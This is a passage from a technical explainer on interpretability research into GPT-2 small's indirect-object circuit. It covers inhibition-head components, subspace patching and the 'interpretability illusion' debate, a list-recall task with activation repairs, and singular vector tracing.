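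Combining these changes gives six cases. The numbers are the average logit difference, which is positive when the model prefers the correct name:

| Name signal | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When the two signals conflict, position has the larger effect. The correct answer's logit is still 1.77 higher than the wrong answer's when only the name is wrong, but 0.99 lower when only the position is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name approximates all six logit differences, where each signal is 1 if original and −1 if inverted, and an unrelated name counts as 0. The average error is 7% of the unaltered logit difference. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for interpretability methods, uses position and name as separate variables in its model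 of the task.

The name signal accounts for some of what single components leave out, but probably not all of it. Using an unrelated name reduces the logit difference by about 31%, and a direction that only selects the first or second name can't restore that part. Position alone preserves about 69% of the logit difference, while one component per head preserves only about 43% of the inhibition score. These measures aren't equivalent, but the loose comparison suggests that some of the position signal also lies outside the top components.

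Wang and colleagues showed that the position signal doesn't depend on absolute place in the text. When they took the inhibition heads' output from prompts with a longer opening, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 against 3.56). They expected most of the signal to be about where a name's first mention lies relative to its second. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) instead describes the signal's dominant part as an instruction to avoid the first or the second name in the opening clause.

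These descriptions are hard to tell apart on IOI prompts. In all 15 templates of Wang and colleagues, the word "and" stands between the two names, so the first name is always two tokens further than the second from the place where one of them is repeated, although the number of tokens between the opening names and that place varies by template. A signal that specified an exact distance would have to change with the template, while a fixed amount of 8.10.1 only needs to push the mover towards the earlier or the later name. This favours order over distance, but prompts with only two names can't be used to test whether the scale distinguishes more than two places. Merullo and colleagues then set three components at once on longer lists.

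### Steering the step before

The inhibition heads get their information from earlier heads, including the duplicate-token head 3.0, whose components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 stood out in the weight analysis. Merullo and colleagues also tested this channel by adding an equal mix of the two components' write directions, multiplied by a chosen number, to the residual stream at one of the two names in the opening clause, just before the inhibition heads.

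Adding or subtracting this signal at either name changed which name the mover avoided. The effect is weaker than that of the inhibition components, with plotted inhibition scores ranging only from −0.3 to 0.3, compared with −1 to 1. Combining components 3.0.0 and 3.0.3 in the same way did not have this effect. The channel is two-dimensional in the sense that two components stand out, but the intervention moves along only one diagonal line in that plane, so it doesn't show whether the two directions have different functions.

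This experiment is also less direct than the scaling of inhibition heads. A duplicate-token head normally writes its signal at the second "John", but the researchers added it at the first mentions of the names. The mover head in layer 9 also reads the added vector when it computes its keys for those names, so part of the effect could bypass the inhibition heads. Repeating the measurement with the mover head's keys held at their original values would show whether it does.

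### Why a single deletion costs so little

The losses are probably small, at 7–14%, because the other inhibition heads keep working. When Wang and colleagues removed all four inhibition heads from their circuit and put them back one at a time, each restored part of the logit difference. Backup movers, which can compensate for a removed mover head, don't explain the small losses, because the inhibition score measures head 9.9's own attention, before any backup head can act.

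Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and suggest that heads are more likely to overlap on a narrow slice of the training text. If so, the four heads could do different things on other text and still send much the same signal on IOI prompts. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, a later paper on low-dimensional signals between attention heads, also reports a good deal of coordination among them.

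Converting attention scores into attention weights also makes the inhibition score fall by a smaller proportion than the signal when a head is removed. Suppose the two names share all of the mover's attention and *d* is the gap between their attention scores. The inhibition score is then (e^*d* − 1) / (e^*d* + 1), so a score of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 1.73. If four heads contributed equally to this gap, removing one would cut it by 25%, to 1.30, but the inhibition score would fall by only 18%, to 0.57. Removing three would leave 25% of the gap but 30% of the inhibition score, or 0.21.

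Under the same assumption, the measured losses of 7–14% mean that one component supplies roughly 10–20% of the gap. Three such components, one each from 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, would supply 30–60%. The score of 0.3 in the keep-one test corresponds to about 36% of the original gap, which agrees reasonably well with the deletion results. The calculation ignores attention to other tokens and treats averages as if they came from a single prompt, so the percentages are approximate.

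## Evidence from swapping the subspace between prompts

Scaling component 8.10.1 by hand moved the attention of mover head 9.9 from one name to the other, but the amounts were arbitrary, and attention is only a step towards the model's answer. Subspace patching instead copies the amount that one prompt naturally produces along a chosen direction into the run on another prompt, then checks whether the answer changes. Everything perpendicular to the direction keeps its value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that patching a single neuron is the special case in which the direction is that neuron's own axis.

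### The patch and its two scores

Call the prompt that supplies the value the source and the prompt that receives it the base. For a unit vector *v*, the patched activation is:

```
patched = base + (source · v − base · v) × v
```

To isolate the position signal, researchers use two IOI prompts that differ only in the order of the opening names, so the right answer in the Mary and John example is "Mary" in both. If *v* encodes which position the mover heads should avoid, the patch should change the model's answer to "John", which is wrong.

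*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and *Talking Heads* report the same two scores:

- **Fractional logit difference decrease** is 1 minus the patched logit difference divided by the original one. If the original is 3.5, a patch that lowers it to 1.75 scores 50%, one that lowers it to 0 scores 100%, and one that turns it into −3.5 scores 200%. A negative score means that the patch helped the model.
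- **Interchange accuracy** is the share of patched runs in which the model predicts the repeated name.

A swap reverses a signal instead of deleting it, so a direction that supplies only half of the logit difference can cause a 100% decrease. For example, a direction that contributes 1.75 to a logit difference of 3.5 will contribute about −1.75 after the swap, and the total will fall to about 0.

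Reversing the position signal alone also can't bring the score to 200%, because the name signal still favours the right answer. Wang and colleagues inverted the position signal in all four inhibition heads at once, which works out to a decrease of 128%.

### How a patch can succeed through an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can change the answer without affecting anything the model normally uses. They first described the problem in a forum post, *An interpretability illusion for activation patching*.

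A two-number activation is enough to see it. Suppose the output depends only on h2, which is 0 on every natural prompt, while h1 is 1 for one name order and −1 for the other. The activation is always (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the output never changes. Now patch along *v* = (1, 1)/√2 from source (1, 0) into base (−1, 0):

1. The source contains 1/√2 of *v* and the base contains −1/√2, so the difference is √2.
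2. Adding √2 × *v* means adding (1, 1).
3. The patched activation is (0, 1), and the output goes from 0 to 1.

Patching h1 alone gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. Patching h2 alone changes nothing, since both prompts have the same h2. Copying the whole activation also leaves the output at 0. Only patching along the diagonal changes the output, because that direction correlates with name order through h1 and affects the output through h2. Makelov and colleagues call h1 disconnected and h2 dormant. They call the result an interpretability illusion because an experimenter who tried only the diagonal would conclude that the model stores name order there.

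Patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives an activation of (0, −1) and an output of −1. The two diagonals have equal and opposite effects, so equivalently, the activation contains two directions that both carry the feature and whose effects always cancel.

### The same test in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect between the inhibition heads and the mover heads. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it made no significant contribution. If changing a single direction in that MLP could still switch the answer, that direction would be a good candidate for an illusion.

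They found one direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until patching along it has the largest possible effect on the logit difference. They also used DAS to find a second direction, in the residual stream just after layer 8. They computed a third, also in the residual stream, from the gradient of three mover heads' attention scores. This direction most changes how those heads divide their attention between the two names. All patches are at the last token.

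They then split each direction into a part that later components read and a part that they don't, and patched along each part separately. This is straightforward for the MLP, because its output weights map at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions to zero. In the residual stream, every direction is read by some later component, so they defined the "read" part there as the 192 dimensions that affect the three movers' queries.

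| What the patch copies | Dimensions | Logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP | 3,072 | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction from DAS | 1 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| – its read part | 1 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| – its unread part | 1 | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 768 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction from DAS | 1 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| – its read part | 1 | 127.5% | 63.1% |
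| – its unread part | 1 | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Residual direction from the gradient | 1 | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| – its read part | 1 | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| – its unread part | 1 | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the small example. Swapping it between prompts has a sizeable effect, but swapping the whole MLP activation has none in the intended direction, and most of the effect disappears when the part of the direction that nothing reads is removed. Overfitting to particular names doesn't explain this, because the test prompts had different names, objects, places and templates from the training prompts. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so success at this kind of search is weak evidence of what the model learned.

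The directions in the residual stream pass this test. The test is weak for the gradient direction, because the gradient of the movers' attention scores necessarily lies almost entirely in the dimensions their queries read (98% of its length). The DAS direction is more informative because its training used only the model's answers. It has 91% of its length in the read dimensions, compared with about half for a random vector, and its cosine similarity with the gradient direction is 0.78. The inhibition heads also write to the DAS direction. This is good evidence that a single direction in the stream carries most of the position signal, though it doesn't show how the individual heads contribute to that signal.

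### What the channel's score compares with

To address the objection, Merullo and colleagues patched the inhibition channel between minimally different IOI prompts. They report a decrease of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%, compared with a baseline of −8% and 0%. They also quote 111.5% and 45.1% for a single vector that Makelov and colleagues obtained "by taking the gradient to directly optimize" it.

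These patches differ in location and size. The baseline patches the whole layer-8 MLP, so it shows what happens when a patch misses the signal altogether. Random components of the inhibition heads would have been a stricter control. The gradient direction, which was not optimised for the model's answer, scored 111.5%, and the optimised direction scored 140.7% and 74.8%. Both are single directions in the residual stream, and the component along each is the sum of what every earlier head and MLP wrote in that direction.

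Merullo and colleagues describe their patch as covering "the subspaces in the inhibition channel", but don't report how many heads or dimensions it covered alongside the scores. They had identified one main component per inhibition head, and they left out head 7.3 in their next experiment because it mattered least. The patch therefore probably covered three or four directions, each in a different head. The result supports a channel that is narrow within each head, but doesn't show that one dimension alone reaches 97.5%.

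Patching the whole residual stream after layer 8 is the most useful comparison because it transfers everything the last token holds about name order. Patching only the channel produces about 79% of that patch's logit effect (97.5% versus 123.6%) and 64% of its interchange accuracy. The two groups may have used different prompts, so these ratios are approximate. Because a swap counts a signal twice, the 97.5% effect also suggests that the channel supplies roughly half of the total logit difference. This share is within the 30–60% of the attention gap that the deletion results implied for three components.

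### The reply: is it an illusion at all?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that it is ordinary for a direction to have a part that later layers ignore, because activations can vary along dimensions that the next weights ignore. On this view, a test that penalises such directions would also reject faithful explanations.

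The main example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (h1, h2, h3) = (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2 × h2 + h3, which equals *x*. The signal runs through h3, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. The read part of this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along the whole direction gives the correct output of 5, but patching along the read part gives only 1.8, which loses 80% of the effect.

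This loss depends on leaving the read part at its length of 0.45. The patching formula requires rescaling it to a unit vector, which makes the hidden numbers (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale and say that this would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss.

The toy network still supports a weaker version of their point. Its output weights read only one direction, so the illusory diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same read part after rescaling and also passes the test, which therefore can't separate the two cases here. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles. A real MLP layer has many read directions and a fixed position in the model, so the example doesn't undermine the result for GPT-2 small.

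The disagreement over the two scores matters more for the inhibition channel. Wu and colleagues regard an interchange accuracy of 4% in the MLP as a failure to find anything. They also note that the logit score can mislead. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the other name taking the rest, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this objection by arguing that several components usually share a signal. Three components that each shift the log-odds by half of the original value would together reliably change the answer, even if none could do so alone.

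For the inhibition heads, the experiments in the reply favour the second view. Wu and colleagues trained a DAS direction in each layer-8 head separately, and every one had an interchange accuracy of 0%, including 8.6 and 8.10. Yet leaving either of these two out of a patch on all the layer-8 heads caused the largest drops, so both matter, and counting only changed answers for single heads would have missed them. Together, 8.6 and 8.10 reached less than 20%, while the full attention output of layer 8 reached about 48% and the residual stream after layer 8 about 70%.

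The two sides are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Atticus Geiger, the lead author of the paper that introduced DAS, co-authored both the reply and the published version of the paper it criticises.

### When a part does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain suspicious patches more generally. They prove that if the model responds roughly linearly to the patch, the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one part can then have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the two-number example, patching the diagonals has effects of 1 and −1, and patching the whole activation has an effect of 0.

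A milder case shows that the excess can arise without a separate hidden pathway. Suppose the source activation differs from the base by (1, 0) and the output is h1 + h2. Patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by about 1.21, because this also moves h2, which is the same in the source and the base. Patching along the perpendicular direction changes the output by about −0.21. An objective that rewards a larger effect will therefore favor the halfway direction over (1, 0), the direction in which the activation changed.

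By this standard, the score of the DAS direction in the residual stream is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. The gradient direction's score isn't inflated, and neither is the inhibition channel's, if the prompts are comparable. The DAS direction's higher score is therefore no reason to prefer it to the directions from the weights.

In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that DAS with a standard training loss had a larger effect than the whole-state patch at most places in the residual stream, including places where the whole-state patch had no significant effect. Changing only the loss, so that it targeted the whole-state effect, removed most of the excess. How a direction was chosen therefore seems to matter more than where the patch is. This weakens the argument by Makelov and colleagues that the residual stream is safer to patch than an MLP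 because every update to a token's representation has to pass through the residual stream. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* relies partly on this argument to defend its own patches.

### How far a direction from the weights escapes

Merullo and colleagues selected their directions by composition score, without reference to the model's answers, which is an advantage here. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* makes a similar case for directions found by an algorithm that makes them as independent of each other as possible. In the two-number example, the amounts along the two diagonals are always equal, so such an algorithm would not separate them.

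The weights also show that the head can write along the component's direction and that the mover's query responds to it, a combination that an illusory direction lacks. The write directions within a head are perpendicular, so patching one component in the head's own output changes only that component's contribution. Patching the same direction in the residual stream would also replace what other heads and MLPs wrote along it.

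The objection can still apply if components partly cancel each other. Suppose one component writes *a* × (1, 1)/√2 and another writes *a* × (1, −1)/√2, always with the same *a*. Their h2 parts cancel, so the head's total output lies along h1, and a later component that reads only h2 receives nothing. Yet each component's write direction overlaps with h2, and patching either component alone changes the output. Deleting one would also have an effect, because the other's h2 part would no longer be cancelled, so the deletion results don't rule this out.

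Complete cancellation is unlikely in the inhibition heads, because swapping the entire output of all four heads reverses the model's preference, and the channel's effect is smaller than that of the whole stream. Partial cancellation is still possible, where other components in the same head undo some of one component's apparent effect. Merullo and colleagues report the two overall scores for their channel, but no split into read and unread parts.

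Splitting the write directions of 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1 would settle whether these components are real channels. The test is to divide each direction into the part that the query of 9.9 reads and the part it doesn't, rescale both to unit length, and patch each separately in the head's output between the same pairs of prompts. The head's whole output should be patched as well. If a component is a real channel, the read part should keep most of the effect, the unread part should have almost none, and patching the component shouldn't have a larger effect than patching the whole head. If the effect largely disappears when the parts are patched separately, the component works like the MLP direction.

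## Evidence from list recall: a capacity limit and a repair

IOI prompts offer the mover head only two names, so a signal to avoid the first or the second is enough to determine the answer. A longer list requires more of the channel, because one number can't easily specify the fourth of seven items. Merullo and colleagues built a task with a variable number of candidates and used it to test how precisely the inhibition components can direct mover head 9.9 to one of them.

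### The Laundry List task

Each prompt has two sentences. The first names N objects to buy. The second goes through N − 1 of them in a new order and stops where the last one should come, and the model has to supply the missing object. The following example with four objects fits their description:

> Today, I need to buy a pencil, a cup, a leash, and a pear. First, I will buy the leash, then the pencil, then the pear, and then the

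The right answer is "cup", the second object in the first list. The objects come from a set of 22 everyday words, and the opening words of both sentences vary. Merullo and colleagues generated 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20, or 4,500 in total.

The reshuffling and the change of wording are meant to keep the model from relying on induction heads, which could handle a second list that simply repeated the first. Instead, the model has to find the one object mentioned only once, as it does with the names in IOI prompts.

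GPT-2 small gets 64% of the prompts right with three objects and about 51% with four, and its accuracy keeps falling as the list grows. Picking a listed object at random would give 33% and 25%, about half the model's accuracy in both cases. Many of its errors come from a strong bias towards the last item. If the missing object is equally likely to be anywhere in a list of N objects, a model that always chose the last one would be right on only 1 in N prompts, so the bias lowers accuracy more on longer lists.

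The inhibition heads are highly active at the end of these prompts, where they attend to the repeated objects and suppress them. This is expected from the IOI results, but it doesn't show that the heads use the same narrow channel when there are more than two candidates.

### One component reaches only the ends of the list

To test this, Merullo and colleagues repeated the scaling experiment that had switched the mover head's attention between two names, this time with three or more objects. Scaling a single component moved attention to the first or last object but did not distinguish among the objects in between.

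The scale of 8.10.1 therefore mostly separates the two ends of a list. Merullo and colleagues relate this to a known tendency of language models to neglect information in the middle of long inputs. The resemblance may be superficial, since models show that tendency when they run normally, while here the researchers set the signal by hand.

### Setting three components at once

They then varied the amounts of three inhibition components together, each from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, giving 21³ = 9,261 combinations. They ran all 250 prompts at every combination, or about 2.3 million runs for each list length, which took about 12 hours on one graphics card.

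The result is a three-dimensional map with one point per combination. Each point's colour shows which list position head 9.9 attended to most, on average over the 250 prompts. The first and last objects each have a large region, and every additional object gets its own wedge. Since the objects differ from prompt to prompt, a point can have a consistent colour only if the signal encodes positions rather than particular words.

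The components that span this map are uncertain. The text lists them as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10, but 8.6.10 was a control in the IOI scaling experiment. The figure with the map describes them as the top three inhibition components, which fits 8.10.1 much better, so 8.6.10 is probably a mistake for 8.10.1. If 8.6.10 were correct, two of the map's axes would belong to the same head, and 8.10 would have run normally throughout. Merullo and colleagues also say that their patch between IOI prompts covered three one-dimensional subspaces, which narrows the earlier estimate of three or four directions to three. Their conference abstract mentions only "a particular 3D subspace".

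The wedges shrink as the list grows and, according to the main text, start to break up at around 9 or 10 objects. The appendix describes the maps as well structured except for artifacts at 8 and 10 objects, so the breakdown doesn't get steadily worse with length.

Most positions also remain within reach despite the limit. According to the plot legends, only the seventh object has no point of its own at 10 objects, and 17 of the 20 positions have at least one at 20 objects. Some of these points may mean little, because a position needs only a slight lead in average attention to determine a point's colour. Still, the limit seems to concern the size and distinctness of the regions more than the number of positions that have one.

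### Why the space divides into wedges

Merullo and colleagues describe the wedges without deriving them, but much of the pattern follows from how attention scores are computed. The argument below is based on the formula and uses invented numbers, not measurements.

Suppose the three components write the amounts *a1*, *a2* and *a3*. Leaving aside the normalisation of the residual stream and the layers in between, the mover head's score for list item *i* is:

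```
score(i) = c(i) + a1 × k1(i) + a2 × k2(i) + a3 × k3(i)
```

Here *k1(i)* is the item's response to the first write direction, *k2(i)* and *k3(i)* are its responses to the other two, and *c(i)* is the part of the score that doesn't depend on the three components. The item with the highest score gets the most attention.

A large positive amount of a single component makes *c(i)* negligible, so the item with the largest response wins. With a large negative amount, the item with the smallest response wins. Any other item can win only at moderate amounts, and only if its *c(i)* is high enough. If the response to 8.10.1 rises or falls steadily along the list, the extremes are the first and last items, the two that the single component reached.

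Adding a second component helps if the items respond to it in a different pattern. Suppose five items have responses of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 to the first component, which separates early from late items, and 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 to the second, which separates the ends from the middle. If *c(i)* is the same for all of them, the scores are:

| *a1* | *a2* | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Winner |
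|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Item 5 |
| 2 | −1 | −8 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Item 4 |
| 0 | −1 | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | Item 3 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −8 | Item 2 |

Scaling both amounts by the same positive factor scales every score equally, so the winner stays the same and each item's region is a wedge that starts at the origin. For example, item 4 wins when *a2* is negative and *a1* is between one and three times the size of *a2*. Items 1 and 5 divide the area not won by items 2, 3 and 4, which includes all of the half where *a2* is positive. The reported map looks quite similar, with large areas for the first and last objects and wedges for the others.

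In this idealised case, two components could reach every item in a list of any length, so indexing a list does not require three, although a third gives the regions more room. If all three components had the same response pattern, using them together would reach no more items than using one. Together they did reach more, so they must respond differently to the middle of the list.

The formula also implies that each region is unbroken. If item 4 has the highest score at two settings, it has the highest score everywhere on the straight line between them, because its lead over every other item changes at a constant rate along the line and is positive at both ends. The fragments at longer lengths must therefore come from something the formula leaves out.

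One candidate is the part of the model between the inhibition heads and the mover head. Head 7.9 writes in layer 7, and the MLPs and the other heads in layer 8 can respond nonlinearly to its output. The normalisation before layer 9 matters less because it divides the whole residual stream at the last token by a single number. This rescales all the items' scores by the same factor, except for the part that comes from the mover head's constant offsets.

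Another is that each point averages the attention weights of 250 prompts with different objects, so the item with the highest average weight need not be the one with the highest weight on most prompts.

The grid could also make a whole region look fragmented, because a wedge narrower than the 10-unit spacing contains only a few grid points. Scanning the narrow wedges in steps of 1 or 2 would show whether they really fracture. This matters for the claim about capacity because the model is not restricted to steps of 10.

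### Does crowding cause the errors?

Merullo and colleagues think the model has learned to represent the positions in this space but can't move through it well enough on its own. They think it does worse on longer lists because each item has a smaller area of the space. The formula supports the idea that crowding hurts recall. Suppose the responses to the first component are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, the responses to the second are their squares, and *a2* is −10. If *a1* points at an item in the middle, that item gets nearly 100% of the attention to the list when there are 3 items, 86% when there are 5, 40% when there are 10 and 19% when there are 20.

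The chosen item still scores highest in each case, but the mover head increasingly copies a mixture of neighbouring objects. Stronger signals would sharpen the choice again. But the score gap between neighbours shrinks with the square of their spacing, so keeping the same gap with 10 items as with 5 would take signals about five times as strong.

The inhibition heads may have the opposite problem, a signal that weakens as the list grows. Suppose a head attends equally to the N − 1 repeated objects, and the contributions are again evenly spaced by position, from −1 for the first to 1 for the last. All N contributions would add up to zero, so the average that the head writes is minus the missing object's contribution, divided by N − 1. This average ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 with 3 objects, but only from −0.11 to 0.11 with 10. The heads surely don't spread their attention this evenly, but any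 head that averages over many repeated objects will have some difficulty indicating the missing one.

The published evidence for crowding is that the regions shrink and accuracy falls as N grows. But longer lists also make other steps harder, such as matching the two lists to identify the missing object. A more direct test would record the three amounts that the heads write on each unmodified prompt and find which object's region they fall in. If crowding causes the errors, the model should tend to go wrong when the amounts fall in a wrong object's region, and its answer should usually be that object.

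The geometry doesn't explain the bias towards the last item either. In the formula, the first and last items have similar positions at opposite ends, so a preference for the last must have another source, such as a higher *c(i)* for recent items or heads whose natural output leans to one side.

### The repair

If the model's own signal often points to the wrong region, correcting it should improve the answers. Merullo and colleagues tested this by setting the three components to an area of the space chosen according to the position of the correct answer. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. They summarise the gain as roughly doubling the list length the model can handle at a given accuracy. The improvement gets smaller on long lists, where they think the channel reaches its capacity.

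The repair relies on knowing the answer, because someone has to find the missing object's position before choosing the settings, and finding it is most of the work in the task. A model that used the supplied position perfectly would get every prompt right, so the accuracies of 86% and, with eight objects, 51% also show how many errors remain when the signal in this channel is correct.

The remaining errors have several possible causes. The researchers mapped the space using head 9.9's attention, but GPT-2 small has other mover heads that may respond differently to the same settings. The settings for middle positions may leave much of the attention on neighbouring objects, as in the formula. Other parts of the model may also directly favour the last item, regardless of what the mover heads do.

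The results therefore show that the later layers can act on a better signal than the one they normally receive, and that three numbers are enough to deliver it. The improvement lasts only while the researchers set the activations. According to the abstract, Merullo and colleagues improved performance on the task by both changing internal representations and editing weights, but the repair they describe for it changes only activations. The weight edits they describe concern inhibition on IOI prompts, in GPT-2 small and in training checkpoints of another model.

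It is also unclear whether they chose the settings on the prompts they used to measure accuracy, since they describe only one set of 250 prompts for each list length. If they took a point from the middle of each position's region, based on where the mover head attends, there was little room for overfitting. If they searched the 9,261 combinations for the most accurate one, the result could be inflated, particularly on long lists. With eight objects, each position is the correct answer in only about 31 prompts, and an accuracy near 50% on 31 prompts has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The best of many settings could easily look better than it is by that much or more.

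With three objects, accuracy rose by 22 points, which is too much for this to explain fully. Each position is the answer in about 83 prompts, and the regions are wide.

We would learn more about the mechanism from a control with the wrong positions. If the three numbers determine which object the model chooses, the settings for the second object should make it answer with the second object about as often when that is wrong as when it is right. Merullo and colleagues show that the settings redirect the mover head's attention in this way, but they report accuracy for settings that match the correct answer. Using one fixed setting for all prompts would also show how much of the gain comes just from removing the heads' normal output, which may be adding to the bias towards the last item.

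### An earlier repair in GPT-2 medium

Merullo and colleagues had made a similar repair a year earlier, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. Their task, Colored Objects, is a simplified version of one from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The prompt gives one solved example, lists three objects of different colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

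On 1,000 such prompts, GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The researchers traced the correct choices mainly to heads they call content gatherers (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15), which attend to the question and pass the mover heads information about which object it refers to. When the researchers blocked attention from the last token to the relevant words in the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance level for three colours.

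The inhibition heads, by contrast, slightly hurt the model's performance. Replacing their outputs with those from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%. The heads spread their signal over all the colour words and the previous answer, without favouring the wrong options.

The researchers then forced the three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) to attend from the last token to the two wrong colours, with half the attention on each. They did the same with 19.1, a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

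| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

None of the prompts that the model had answered correctly became wrong. The gain from the negative mover head is less informative, because pointing a head that lowers scores at the wrong answers is close to ruling them out by hand. The inhibition heads must work mainly through other heads, and those heads changed as the IOI circuit predicts. On the 496 prompts that the model had originally got right, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7. Their direct contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled.

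They speculate that GPT-2 medium doesn't use its inhibition heads properly on its own because the information about which object the question concerns isn't ready in time. The layer numbers make this plausible. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12, with a weaker one in layer 13, while the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, and a head can't use what another head in the same layer or a later one writes. They add that deeper models might avoid the problem by having more heads that can do the same job in later layers.

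In both repairs, the researchers used the correct answer to decide what to change, which is a weakness, but the two experiments show different things about the channel. In the earlier one, the researchers changed only where the inhibition heads attend, and each head wrote whatever its full OV matrix produces for those tokens. The message could contain the colour's identity as well as its position, in up to 64 dimensions per head. The experiment therefore shows that the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works on another task, but not that it uses only a few dimensions. On the Laundry List task, the researchers replaced the heads' whole output with fixed directions, so the heads could not pass on any information about the words.

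With three options, the two interventions have effects of similar size. Directing the inhibition heads to the wrong colours removed about 63% of the errors in GPT-2 medium, and setting the three components removed about 61% of the errors in GPT-2 small. The models and tasks differ, so the close match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a low-dimensional signal about position alone can be roughly as useful as the heads' full output, at least on short lists.

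Together, the two tasks are reasonable evidence that models use the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads more generally, to choose between candidates in the text. How far this extends is less certain. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites the Colored Objects study as evidence that models can reuse a circuit, along with a later study that found the IOI circuit reused, with additional connections, on varied prompts. It warns against assuming that a circuit will or will not be reused in other settings.

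### Larger models on the same task

Because GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, Merullo and colleagues also ran the Laundry List prompts on larger models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including some from Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's Pythia families. These models also get worse as the list grows, but more slowly. The largest Pythia model, with more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, stays highly accurate up to about 10 objects, roughly the length at which the map in GPT-2 small starts to break up.

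Merullo and colleagues expect models with more capacity to develop mechanisms that can handle more objects. The comparison measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the larger models have a similar space with more room or solve the task in another way, for example by relying more on the identity of the words than on their positions. Merullo and colleagues leave that question to future work.

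## Evidence from tracing attention on single prompts

The list-recall maps average the attention of mover head 9.9 over 250 prompts and use write directions that Merullo and colleagues had picked out beforehand, so they don't show what made the head attend to a particular word on a particular prompt. Franco and Crovella address this question with a method called singular vector tracing. They start with the head that reads the signal, split its QK matrix into slices, and find the few slices that produced a single attention score. Then they look for the earlier heads that wrote along the query directions of those slices. The method takes one run of the model per prompt and needs no altered prompt for comparison.

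### One attention score as 64 contributions

An attention score is the sum of what the 64 slices contribute. If slice *k* has the query direction *u_k*, the strength *σ_k* and the key direction *v_k*, and *x_d* and *x_s* are the residual streams at the attending and the attended token, the score is:

```
score(d, s) = sum over all 64 slices of (x_d · u_k) × σ_k × (v_k · x_s)
```

Franco and Crovella hypothesize that only a few of these terms are large when a head responds to a specific feature in each of the two tokens. The large terms need not come from the strongest slices, because a term's size also depends on how much of the slice's two directions the tokens contain.

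To separate signal from noise, they define the noise as the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, and keep the rest. Suppose a head had only seven slices, which contribute 10, 6, 2, 1, 1, −1 and −3 to a score of 16. The last five contributions add up to 0, so they count as noise. The first two are the signal, and they add up to the whole score.

The next step is to find out who wrote the signal. If an earlier head added the vector *o* to the stream at token *d*, its contribution through the query is:

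```
contribution = sum over the kept slices of √σ_k × (u_k · o)
```

The square root splits each slice's strength equally between the query and key sides, and a matching formula with *v_k* covers what earlier heads wrote at the attended token. The formula leaves out how much of *v_k* the attended token contains, so it is better for ranking those heads than for calculating the exact change in the score.

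Franco and Crovella keep the smallest group of heads that supplies 70% of the total contribution. They then repeat the procedure from each head in the group that is "firing", meaning that it puts more than half of its attention on a single token. They leave out attention to the first token of the prompt, which heads tend to focus on when they contribute little, and they don't count MLPs as sources of the contribution.

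### What the slices show on IOI prompts

The tests used 256 IOI prompts with 106 different names. A firing head usually needed 20 slices or fewer, and often only 2 or 3. The numbers were similarly small on 256 unrelated text passages.

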